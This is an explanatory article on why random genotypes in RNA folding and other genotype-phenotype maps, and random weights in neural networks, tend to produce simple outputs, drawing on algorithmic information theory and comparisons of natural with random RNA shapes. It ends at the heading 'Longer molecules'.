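# Bias toward simple outputs in genotype-phenotype maps and in neural network parameter-function maps

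## What are genotype-phenotype maps and parameter-function maps?

A genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype (a trait or structure) to each genotype (the heritable information that produces it). Mutation changes genotypes and natural selection acts on phenotypes, so the map determines which new traits mutation can produce, and how often. In the maps that biologists have studied in detail, randomly drawn genotypes produce a few phenotypes very often and most others almost never, and the common phenotypes tend to be simple.

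An artificial neural network has a map of the same form. Its input is the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its output is the function that the network computes with them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined this parameter-function map and argued that it too favours simple outputs. If they are right, this bias may partly explain both which phenotypes evolve and which functions networks learn, alongside natural selection and the training objective.

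### One RNA molecule

RNA is the usual first example because a single molecule carries both the genotype and the phenotype. The molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U, and the order of the bases is the genotype. The chain folds back on itself because G pairs with C, A with U and, less often, G with U. Biologists treat the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, as the phenotype because it affects what the molecule can do and a computer can predict it quickly.

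For example, the lowest-energy structure of the sequence GGGGAAAACCCC is ((((....)))), according to *Vienna*, Yesselman's guide to a Python interface for the standard folding software. Matching brackets represent two bases that pair, and dots represent unpaired bases. The four Gs at one end pair with the four Cs at the other, and the As form a loop between them.

A mutation changes the genotype, in the simplest case by replacing one base with another. Replacing the second G with an A makes this structure impossible, because A does not pair with C. Replacing the C opposite that G with a U may preserve the structure, since G and U can pair. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, point out that mutations in loops are much more likely than mutations in paired stretches to leave the structure unchanged. Biologists call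 a mutation neutral if it leaves the phenotype unchanged, and they call all the genotypes that produce one phenotype its neutral set.

The pairing rules allow six combinations at each of the four pairs in ((((....)))) and any of four bases at each loop position, so 6⁴ × 4⁴ = 331,776 sequences could form this structure. Fewer do, because many of them have a lower-energy alternative. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) folded all 16,777,216 RNA sequences of length 12 and found 117,253 in the structure's neutral set. The phenotype frequency, f, is the share of all genotypes that produce a phenotype, here 117,253 / 16,777,216, or about 0.7%. About 85% of the sequences do not fold at all. Among the 57 structures that contain pairs, the most common has 218,567 sequences and the rarest, (.(.....).)., has 54, a ratio of roughly 4,000 to one.

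Fitness depends on the genotype only through the phenotype. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, define fitness as a number assigned to a phenotype in a given environment that summarises how well organisms with that phenotype survive and reproduce. In RNA models, the researcher often picks a target structure and scores each molecule by how closely its structure resembles the target. All members of a neutral set then have the same fitness, and a population can move through the set one neutral mutation at a time.

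That possibility answered an old puzzle, recounted in *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020). Salisbury had observed that the possible proteins vastly outnumber all the proteins that have ever existed on Earth, and concluded that mutation had almost no chance of finding one that works. Maynard Smith replied that working proteins form connected networks, so evolution can move from one to another without passing through useless ones. The networks do have gaps, however. In the length-12 map, the neutral set of ((((....)))) falls into 21 separate pieces, largely because changing a G–C pair into a C–G pair takes two mutations, the first of which breaks the pair.

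These counts all use the standard map, which assigns each RNA sequence only its lowest-energy structure, although a real molecule switches among several. *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure* (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023) includes the other structures by redefining f as the probability that a genotype produces the phenotype, averaged over all genotypes. For length 12, this raised the number of phenotypes from 48 to 271. Aguirre and colleagues counted 58 with the standard map, including the unfolded state, and the difference from 48 presumably reflects different energy parameters in the software. The frequencies still differed by orders of magnitude under the new definition, so the unevenness does not come from ignoring the other structures.

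### A map small enough to list

Greenbury and Ahnert also devised an artificial map simple enough to work through by hand. A genotype is a string of 0s and 1s. Its coding part runs from the left end through the first appearance of 11, and any digits after that have no effect. Each distinct coding part is a phenotype. Strings without 11 share a single "undefined" phenotype, much as RNA sequences that do not fold share the unfolded state. With four digits, there are sixteen genotypes and five phenotypes.

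| Phenotype | Genotypes in its neutral set | Phenotype frequency f | Chance if one draws phenotypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| undefined | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001, 1010 | 8/16 = 50% | 20% |
| 11 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 4/16 = 25% | 20% |
| 011 | 0110, 0111 | 2/16 = 12.5% | 20% |
| 0011 | 0011 | 1/16 = 6.25% | 20% |
| 1011 | 1011 | 1/16 = 6.25% | 20% |

The last two columns show the probability of each phenotype under two ways of sampling. Choosing one of the sixteen genotypes uniformly at random gives the phenotype "undefined" half the time. Choosing uniformly among the five phenotypes instead gives each one a fifth of the time. The two rarest phenotypes together make up an eighth of the draws by genotype and two fifths of the draws by phenotype.

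Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, call these procedures G-sampling and P-sampling, and define phenotype bias by the difference between them. The two would agree if every phenotype had the same number of genotypes. Biologists can compare natural structures with both samples to see which sample they resemble more. P-sampling is harder in practice. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, note that generating structures directly, by assigning permitted pairs at random, produces some structures that no sequence folds into.

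Mutation starts from the genotypes a population already has, not from a random point in the whole space, so it matters whether phenotypes that are common overall are also common among the neighbours of a given neutral set. In the four-digit map they roughly are. There are 32 possible single-digit changes to the eight undefined genotypes. Twenty leave the phenotype undefined, five produce 11, three produce 011, two produce 0011 and two produce 1011. The ranking matches the table, though the differences are smaller. Individual genotypes can depart from this ranking considerably. No single change to 0000 produces a new phenotype, and the only new phenotype one change away from 0001 is 0011, one of the rarest.

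RNA behaves similarly. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, mutations from a large connected piece of one neutral set produced other phenotypes at rates roughly proportional to those phenotypes' overall frequencies. Exceptions included some fairly frequent phenotypes that no single mutation from that piece could reach.

### A neural network as the same kind of object

The smallest neural network is one artificial neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The three numbers w₁, w₂ and b are its weights. Practitioners call b a bias, but this is unrelated to the bias toward simple outputs. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, the neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical function AND. If w₁ increases to 1.1, the neuron still computes AND, so this change is the counterpart of a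 neutral mutation. If b increases to −0.5, the neuron computes OR.

This map is also small enough to enumerate if each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, twelve make the neuron always output 0 and four make it always output 1, so 16 settings produce one of the two simplest functions. The other eleven each produce a different function. More settings give "always 0" than "always 1" because a sum of exactly zero is treated as a 0. This difference vanishes when weights vary continuously and symmetrically around zero.

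Larger networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each, a single binary output and about 2,000 weights. Seven binary inputs allow 128 input patterns, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or around 3.4 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of them.

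Because the weights are continuous, one cannot count their settings as one counts genotypes. Instead, one chooses a probability distribution over the weights, and the phenotype frequency becomes the probability that weights drawn from it give a particular function. Together, these probabilities form the prior over functions, which describes the network before training.

Training starts from randomly drawn weights and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a small step in those directions. It repeats this with new batches until the loss is low. This process resembles evolution only loosely, because mutations arise regardless of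 whether they help, while each SGD step is calculated to lower the loss. SGD also changes a single network rather than a population.

The two processes do have a similar surplus of possible results. Suppose the examples cover 64 of the 128 input patterns. Then 2⁶⁴ functions, more than ten billion billion, match every example and differ only on the patterns not used in training. A loss that measures only errors on the examples is equally low for all of these functions, so it cannot explain why a network ends up with one rather than another. Trained networks nevertheless tend to do well on new inputs, which researchers call generalising. They do so even though they are able to learn functions that generalise badly. In an experiment cited by Valle Pérez and colleagues, networks memorised random labels for the images of a standard data set in not much more time than they needed for the correct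 labels.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate support: that some outputs are more frequent than others, that the frequent outputs are simple, and that search ends up at the frequent outputs.

Phenotype bias is the claim that some outputs are far more frequent than others, which can be checked in small maps by counting. According to Greenbury and Ahnert, 95% of the 1.1 × 10¹² RNA sequences of length 20 fold into just a tenth of the 11,218 structures. Manrubia and colleagues describe strong bias as one of the most striking properties that these maps share, but its strength varies. Martin (2026) compared three biological models in *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*. Frequencies ranged over several orders of magnitude for RNA and for polyominoes, which are self-assembling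 tiles used to model protein complexes, but differed less in a model of proteins folding on a lattice. About 62% of the lattice sequences have more than one lowest-energy structure, and Martin suggests that the frequencies may be more even because each of these genotypes spreads its weight over several phenotypes.

Simplicity bias is the further claim that the frequent outputs are the ones with short descriptions. Bias alone does not imply it, since a rule could send half of all inputs to one long string with no pattern. But such a rule would have to contain the string, so it would itself be complicated. An argument from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, develops this idea to limit how frequent a complex output of a simple map can be. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) lists conditions for this argument: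 the map must be simple, several inputs must share an output, and there must already be enough bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues state that the argument does not prove that any map is biased. In Greenbury and Ahnert's Fibonacci map, which uses strings of 0s and 1s, the link between frequency and simplicity holds exactly for every defined phenotype. A phenotype with a coding part of l digits has frequency 2⁻ˡ, so each extra digit of description halves the frequency.

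The claim about search is the most contested of the three, because random sampling alone cannot establish it. The standard objection in biology is that a fitter phenotype multiplies exponentially faster than its rivals, so differences in how often mutation produces each one soon stop mattering. The reply is that selection can act only on phenotypes that have already appeared. If mutation produces a moderately good phenotype often and a better one very rarely, the moderately good one may spread through the whole population before the better one appears, an outcome biologists call the arrival of the frequent. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024) simulated this contest in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*. Its outcome depends on population size and mutation rate as well as on the map.

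For neural networks, the corresponding gap is between the prior over functions and what SGD does. Valle Pérez and colleagues bridged it with an assumption they called informal, that SGD samples the region of weights with zero training error close to uniformly. This may be roughly true, or true only for some networks and tasks. Testing it requires training networks and comparing the results, because sampling random networks can't settle the question. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this for small Boolean problems in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, treating architecture, training algorithm and the structure of the data as separate causes of the result.

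Two functions that fit the same examples equally well can behave differently on inputs outside those examples, much as two RNA sequences with the same fold can give rise to different mutants. If evolutionary search finds frequent phenotypes, a related question is whether neural network training finds frequent functions.

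## Why do random inputs tend to give simple outputs?

The usual explanation for why frequent outputs are also simple begins with random typing. On a keyboard of M keys, the chance of typing one particular 1,000-character string is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰, whether the string is 010101… or has no pattern. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, then suppose that a computer runs the keystrokes as a program. The 21 characters of `print "01" 500 times;` produce the same 1,000 digits, and the chance of typing them is 1/M²¹. With 50 keys, that is about one in 5 × 10³⁵, compared with about one in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ for typing the digits directly. Running the keystrokes as a program doesn't make a string without a pattern more likely, because its program has to contain the whole string.

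*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) compares this with Richard Dawkins's illustration of natural selection. Dawkins's procedure types letters at random but keeps each correct one, so it reaches the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in a number of keystrokes proportional to the phrase's length. But the procedure changes the phrase itself, while a mutation changes the genotype, which is more like a program than like the finished text.

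### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x and then stops. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The choice of machine matters little for long strings, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program of fixed length. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits.

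Levin's coding theorem, from 1974, connects complexity with probability. If coin flips determine each bit of the program, the probability P(x) that the machine produces x satisfies

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The lower limit is easy to see. The shortest program has K(x) bits, so coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−K(x)), and any other program for x can only add to this. The upper limit is harder to prove. It means that all the longer programs for x together add no more than a constant factor. Each extra bit in the shortest description therefore roughly halves the probability.

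The theorem does not apply directly to RNA folding or to a developing organism. Nobody can compute K(x) in general, because that would mean running every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of them will never stop. The constant c is also unknown, and for short strings it could be larger than the differences one wants to measure. Finally, the proof requires a machine that can carry out any computation, whereas RNA folding takes a sequence of fixed length and always yields a result.

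### A bound for ordinary maps

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that does not need a universal machine. Anyone who has the map and knows the length of its inputs can run it on every input and list each output x with its probability P(x). A standard coding method then gives each output a label of about 1 + log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so common outputs have short labels. For example, an output produced by 1/1,024 of the inputs gets a label of about 11 bits. Since the label and the map are enough to identify the output, its shortest description given the map cannot be much longer than 11 bits. An output that needs 40 bits given the map must therefore come from a much smaller fraction of the inputs.

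If the map itself has a short description, including it adds only a small fixed cost, and the limit then depends on K(x) alone. Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with a computable stand-in, the descriptional complexity K̃(x), and obtained

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

For a genotype-phenotype map, P(x) is the phenotype frequency f. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. The limit on P(x) halves each time K̃(x) rises by 1/a.

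The bound has five conditions. The map's description must stay short as the inputs get longer, as it does in RNA folding, where the same pairing rules apply to sequences of every length. The map must have many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. It must be nonlinear, because a linear map cannot favour any of its outputs. It must not produce many strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to compression software.

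Dingle and colleagues estimate a using the fact that the limit should fall to about 1/N for the most complex output, where N is the number of outputs. If b is zero, its default value, a is approximately log₂(N) divided by the largest complexity. RNA sequences of 55 bases have around 10¹³ structures, which gives a = 0.32, so the limit halves with about every three additional units of complexity. A small sample of outputs gives a better value for b than the default.

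The complexity measure is based on a method that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts a string from left to right into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before, so repetitive strings give few words. For RNA, Dingle and colleagues write a dot as 00, a left bracket as 10 and a right bracket as 01, so the structure (((...)))... becomes 101010000000010101000000. The method divides this string into five words: 1, 0, 10100, 0000001 and 0101000000. The last word repeats an earlier stretch because the string ends before a new one appears. Read backwards, the string gives four words. The measure averages the two counts and multiplies the result by log₂ of the string's length, which gives 4.5 × log₂ 24, or about 20.6.

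They tested the bound on several unrelated maps.

| Map | Random input | Output | Outputs that take up half the inputs | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNA folding, 55 bases | base sequence | pairing pattern | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Circadian clock, nine differential equations | 15 parameters | rises and falls in one concentration over 50 time steps | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Financial trading model | random noise | price above or below its equilibrium at 40 time steps | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 |
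| L-systems, a model of plant growth | growth rules | branching pattern | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 |

For the circadian clock, they multiplied each parameter by one of eight factors between 0.25 and 2 and ran the equations for a million random combinations. The trading model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks move a price that tends to drift back toward its average. There are about 10³³ RNA sequences of 55 bases, too many to fold them all, so they folded 20,000 random ones and used separate software to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure (its neutral set size).

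In all four maps, the highest probabilities fell as complexity rose, roughly along the predicted bound. Most sampled clock outputs lay within one or two orders of magnitude of it. The slope is the stricter part of the test because a came from the number of outputs and their largest complexity, whereas b came from the sampled probabilities. For RNA, the default b = 0 still gave a reasonable bound. The pattern was much less clear in RNA sequences of around ten bases, so the bound is least reliable in the small maps that are easiest to enumerate.

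Johnston and colleagues found the same trend in a model of the yeast cell cycle with 60 equations and 156 parameters. The concentration curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent in their sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the bound to neural networks.

The bound applies to individual outputs. One simple output can be far more likely than one complex output, but there are usually many more complex outputs, so a random input will not necessarily give a simple output.

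### Counting the free sites

A more mechanical explanation does not need Turing machines. Some sites in a genotype are constrained, so changing them changes the phenotype, and others are free. If r sites are free and each can hold any of k letters, kʳ genotypes produce the same phenotype. *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding* also includes this count.

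In a sequence of 20 letters drawn from an alphabet of four, a phenotype that fixes five sites leaves 15 free and so has 4¹⁵ genotypes, or about 1.07 billion. A phenotype that fixes 15 sites has 4⁵, or 1,024, which is fewer by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. The argument from description length gives the same ratio. Specifying one of four letters takes two bits, so the phenotypes take 10 and 30 bits to describe, and their frequencies are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³⁰.

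Dawkins's biomorphs show how such free sites arise. A biomorph is a branching figure that a computer draws from nine whole-number genes. The ninth gene sets the number of drawing stages, and in the version that Martin and colleagues studied, each of the other eight can take seven values. With one stage, the figure is a single vertical line whose length depends on one of these eight genes. The other seven have no effect, so at least 7⁷ = 823,543 genotypes give the same figure. With two stages, the figure has up to three lines and five genes have no effect, so at least 7⁵ = 16,807 genotypes give each figure. With four stages, the figure has up to 15 lines and only one gene has no effect, so the minimum is seven genotypes. Martin and colleagues generated the figures for all 46 million genotypes and found that the relation between frequency and complexity was consistent with the 2018 bound.

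Free sites also explain why there are so many rare phenotypes. In the Fibonacci map, each extra digit in the coding part multiplies the number of phenotypes by about 1.6, while the frequency of each one halves. There are therefore a few large neutral sets and many small ones. Greenbury and Ahnert note that RNA has more phenotypes with large neutral sets than this count would give. They suggest this is because the same loop in a different position counts as a different structure.

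Some RNA sites are only partly constrained. Each base pair in a structure multiplies the number of compatible sequences by 6/16, whereas fixing both bases would multiply it by 1/16. Counting free sites explains why phenotype frequencies differ, but it implies simplicity bias only if complex phenotypes constrain more of the genotype than simple ones do. This holds for the biomorphs because extra lines require extra genes.

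### Simple outputs that are rare

Unlike Levin's theorem, the 2018 bound sets no lower limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives an example from RNA sequences of 15 bases. The structures `((.(.(...).).))` and `.((.((...)).)).` are both symmetric and have the same descriptional complexity, 21.4, but the second is about 560 times as frequent. The first includes base pairs with no other pair next to them, which are physically hard to form. The rarest structure of length 12, `(.(.....).).`, also has such pairs.

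Only unusually ordered sequences fold into the rarer of the two 15-base structures. The most complex of them has a complexity of 8.6, compared with 21.4 for the more common structure. Ordered sequences are scarce, so random sampling seldom produces outputs far below the limit. Dingle and colleagues calculated that outputs at least Δ bits below it together take up no more than about 2^(1−Δ) of the inputs, or 0.2% for Δ = 10. In eight maps, this combined share fell roughly as predicted as Δ increased. The limit is therefore a reasonable guide to what a random genotype will produce, but it poorly predicts the frequency of a particular simple phenotype chosen in advance.

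### Maps without simplicity bias

Dingle, Camargo and Louis also built a map that fails their first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 binary digits by a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, then turns each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. The map is strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the frequent outputs are no simpler than the rest. Describing the matrix requires listing its 1,024 random entries, so the pattern in an output depends mostly on the matrix.

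They then varied the complexity of the matrix directly by generating 25,000 circulant matrices of size 20 × 20. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines all the others. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. This is good evidence that the map's complexity matters, because its size and general form stayed the same.

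Lattice proteins are a less artificial exception. In the hydrophobic/polar (HP) model, a chain of two kinds of amino acid folds on a square grid. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues found no simplicity bias in chains of 25 units (*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, 2025), and a version with 36-unit chains that allows only compact shapes gave similarly weak results. One likely reason is that the probabilities in the 25-unit model span only one or two orders of magnitude, so there is little bias of any kind to explain. The chains may also be too short, or the Lempel–Ziv measure may miss the patterns that matter in these shapes.

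The last possibility is a concern for the whole approach, since a researcher could keep changing the complexity measure until the bound fits. Some evidence lessens this concern. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues measured the complexity of simulated seal teeth by the number of cusps and, separately, by the number of distinctly oriented patches on the surface. Simple teeth were more frequent by both measures. They also replaced a measure designed for polyominoes with a generic one that compresses a grid of filled and empty squares, and simplicity bias remained. However, no measure has yet revealed the bias in lattice proteins.

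### An exact theory for layered machines

The 2018 bound limits probabilities but does not give their exact values. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, derived exact values for one family of maps, based on machines made of layers of nodes. Each node computes a Boolean function of all k nodes in the layer below. A Boolean function is a rule that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The input to the map is a random choice of function for every node, and the output is the function that the whole machine computes.

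In Fink's example, your mood, happy or sad, depends on Alice's and Bob's moods, which each depend on Carol's and Dan's. You, Alice and Bob each have 16 possible rules, which gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations but only 16 ways for your mood to depend on Carol's and Dan's. If these 16 were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 6%. But you are always happy in 680 combinations, or 17%, and always sad in another 17%. You are happy exactly when at least one of Carol and Dan is happy in 5% of combinations, and you copy Carol in 4%.

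The reason is repeated sampling. Carol and Dan have four possible combinations of moods. For each one, Alice's and Bob's random rules determine which of the four entries in your rule applies. The combined rule therefore consists of four random draws from your rule, with repeats allowed. If your rule has three happy entries and one sad one, the chance that all four draws are happy is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. Once every entry is the same, more layers cannot restore the variety. Population geneticists use the same arithmetic for genetic drift, in which chance alone can remove all but one variant from a small population.

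Adding a layer raises the probability of each constant function from 17% to 25%, and another raises it to 31%. In very deep machines it approaches 50%, so the other functions have almost no chance of appearing. With more inputs per node, however, a strong bias develops among the other functions before the constant ones become dominant at a depth of around 2ᵏ layers. Near that depth, a function with information content I has a probability close to 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits needed to state how many entries in its truth table are 1s and then which ones they are. The theory agreed with Fink's enumeration of every machine with two inputs per node up to a depth of four, and with samples of two million for larger machines, which could not be fully enumerated.

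Fink's definition of simplicity is narrower than Kolmogorov complexity, because I depends only on the number of 1s. Copying Carol is a simpler rule than being happy when exactly one of Carol and Dan is happy, but both rules have two happy entries and so the same probability. With eight inputs, "copy the first input" has a very short program, but it is exactly as rare as a patternless function with the same number of 1s. The theory therefore establishes a bias toward functions that nearly always give the same answer. Many other simple functions remain rare, as the 2018 bound allows.

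In Fink's machines, the random functions are the inputs to the map, and the map itself is only the wiring, which has a short description. The machines are therefore consistent with the result for random matrices. Fink conjectures that simplicity bias arises whenever a process repeatedly applies local rules that are irreversible, meaning that their outputs do not determine their inputs. If true, this would help explain why such different maps share the bias. So far, the only support beyond this architecture is an unpublished result for branching machines without loops.

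### From random genotypes to mutations

Because mutation starts from existing genotypes, it also matters how likely it is to turn one phenotype, x, into another, y. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derived a corresponding bound:

P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(y|x) − b).

Here P(x→y) is the probability that one random mutation, in a random genotype from the neutral set of x, produces y. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by joining the two strings, measuring the complexity of the result and subtracting the complexity of x. K(y|x) is low if y is simple or if y resembles x, even when both are complex. Mutations should therefore mostly produce phenotypes that are very simple or similar to the current one.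 The phenotype most similar to x is x itself, so the bound also allows the high rates of neutral mutation seen in these maps, but as an upper limit it doesn't guarantee them.

They first tested this on an RNA structure of 40 bases, using conditional complexity to predict which of two phenotypes mutation was more likely to produce. The predictions were correct 86% of the time when they drew the phenotypes in proportion to their probability, and 79% when they drew them uniformly. The complexity of y alone was a poor predictor. For a 20-unit stretch of a human antibody, the figures were 79% and 77%. There, the complexity of y alone gave similar values to the conditional measure, probably because the starting structure was very simple.

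The 2025 study extended the test to five more maps and applied three increasingly strict standards: that probability falls as conditional complexity rises, that the highest probabilities lie along a straight line, and that the line has the predicted slope. The circadian clock met the first standard for 95% of the starting phenotypes, the random matrix map for 88%, and the polyominoes for only 39%. Few cases met all three standards. Lattice proteins sometimes met the standards statistically, but the points formed two clusters with nothing between them, and Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive.

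The matrix result is surprising because that map has no simplicity bias when one samples genotypes at random. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues suggest that the result arises because the map is only moderately complex. Their matrix has 225 entries, whereas a random assignment of its 32,768 genotypes to phenotypes would take around 490,000 bits to describe. A more direct reason is that changing one digit of the genotype changes each sum in the matrix calculation by at most one, so most digits of the phenotype usually stay the same. Similar phenotypes are therefore likely to be neighbours, even though simple phenotypes are not especially frequent.

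Neither bound includes natural selection, which can favor complex outputs. Experiments that interfere with tooth development simplify teeth more often than they make them more complex, as the tooth model would suggest. Yet the 2025 study cites evidence that teeth have become more complex in most groups of mammals, probably because of diet.

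## Do the RNA shapes found in nature match those of random sequences?

With RNA, researchers can check directly whether organisms end up with the phenotypes that random genotypes produce most often. Databases hold many thousands of natural non-coding RNAs, which function in the cell themselves instead of encoding a protein, and the same software can predict how both these and random sequences fold. For molecules of up to 126 bases, the broad shapes that occur and their frequencies are largely the same in both sets. It is less clear whether this happens despite selection or because selection only weakly favors some of these shapes over others.

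### Neutral sets of natural molecules

The first comparisons were of neutral set size, the number of sequences that fold into a given structure. Counting these sequences is impossible even at 50 bases, where there are about 10³⁰ sequences and fewer than one in 100 million fold into a typical natural structure. Jörg and colleagues therefore estimated the number in steps. They measured the share of all sequences that fold to within a certain distance of the target structure, then the share of those that fold to within a slightly smaller distance, and so on down to an exact match. Each share is large enough to measure by sampling, and their product is the share of all sequences that fold into the target.

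They applied this to 82 natural RNAs of 30 to 50 bases. Fewer than one in 10,000 structures drawn by P-sampling, which gives every structure the same chance, had a larger neutral set than the typical natural molecule. The natural structures were hardly unusual among those of random sequences (G-sampling). At 50 bases, the median neutral set had 9.1 × 10²¹ sequences for natural RNAs and 3.6 × 10²¹ for random ones. The sample of 38 natural molecules was too small to show whether this difference was real.

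Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, extended the comparison to whole distributions and to lengths from 20 to 126 bases. At 55 bases, the 0.1% of structures that account for about three quarters of random sequences also account for about three quarters of the natural molecules in fRNAdb, a database of functional RNA.

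The number of stacks, or unbroken runs of base pairs, gave the same result. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself, has three stacks at this length, which is close to the most common number among random sequences. Structures drawn uniformly average about ten. Natural molecules had slightly more base pairs than random ones, a difference the 2015 study attributes to selection for stability.

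Almost every full structure in fRNAdb appeared only once, so its natural frequency was unknown. This work therefore compared properties of the structures rather than individual structures.

### From folds to shapes

In bracket notation, moving a single base pair creates a new structure, although related molecules often differ in this way and still work. *Abstract shapes of RNA* (Giegerich, Voß and Rehmsmeier, 2004) introduced a coarser description that groups similar structures. A pair of square brackets represents a helix of any length, and an underscore represents any stretch of unpaired bases.

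In the fold `((.((.((...))))..((..((...))..))))..`, an outer helix encloses two arms. The first arm has a bulge, with unpaired bases on one side of the helix, and the second has an internal loop, with unpaired bases on both sides. The fold's five descriptions match an example in the University of Vienna's *RNA Structures*, and BiBiServ's *RNA structure and shape combinatorics* lists the features that each level keeps.

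| Level | Shape | What this level newly discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `[_[_[]]_[_[]_]]_` | lengths of helices and unpaired stretches |
| 2 | `[[_[]][_[]_]]` | unpaired bases between arms and outside the outer helix |
| 3 | `[[[]][[]]]` | unpaired bases in bulges and internal loops, though the break in the helix still shows |
| 4 | `[[][[]]]` | bulges |
| 5 | `[[][]]` | internal loops |

Level 5 keeps only the number of helices and how they branch. The cloverleaf of transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery, is written `[[][][]]`, which means one helix enclosing three others.

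### The comparison with RNAcentral

In 2021, Dingle and colleagues directly measured how often these shapes occur in nature. They folded five million random sequences at each of the two shortest lengths and one million at each of the others. They also folded every distinct non-coding RNA sequence of the same lengths in the RNAcentral database, and converted all the folds to shapes. They used level 3 for the two shortest lengths and level 5 for the rest, so that shapes would repeat often enough to give reliable frequencies.

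| Bases | Level | Natural sequences | Natural shapes | Of these, found by random sampling | Correlation of log frequencies | Possible shapes (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3 | 3,160 | 18 | 18 | 0.92 | 10⁴ |
| 55 | 3 | 8,619 | 63 | 63 | 0.93 | 10⁷ |
| 70 | 5 | 78,075 | 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 10⁶ |
| 85 | 5 | 76,143 | 25 | 24 | 0.86 | 10⁸ |
| 100 | 5 | 20,314 | 35 | 35 | 0.95 | 10⁹ |
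| 126 | 5 | 14,318 | 68 | 68 | 0.92 | 10¹² |

Random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. At 126 bases, the sample was a million sequences out of roughly 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible ones. Shapes that were common among random sequences were also common in the database, and the frequencies agreed over several orders of magnitude. The correlations use the logarithms of these frequencies, so an individual shape can still be several times more or less common than predicted. They also leave out shapes missing from the database. At 55 bases, random sampling produced 183 shapes, and the database contained 63 of them.

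Finding only 68 shapes out of 10¹² is less striking than it sounds, because 14,318 sequences can have at most 14,318 shapes, so the fraction had to be tiny. The estimate of 10¹² comes from a formula by Nebel and Scheid, which may count shapes that no sequence folds into.

Comparing natural sequences with a similar number of random ones is more informative. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* (Ghaddar and Dingle, 2023) reports that 30,000 random sequences of 100 bases gave 42 different shapes, while 20,223 natural sequences of the same length gave 35. If a billion shapes were equally likely, nearly all of the 20,223 natural molecules would have different ones.

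Dingle and colleagues propose random sampling as a null model, which gives the result to expect if selection on shape had no effect. Researchers would then look for selection in departures from that result. The model predicts the frequency of every shape without being fitted to the natural data, so comparing it with those data is a demanding test. P-sampling is a much weaker rival. Ruling it out does not rule out selection, because someone who thinks selection determines RNA shapes has no reason to expect all shapes to be equally common.

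### Longer molecules

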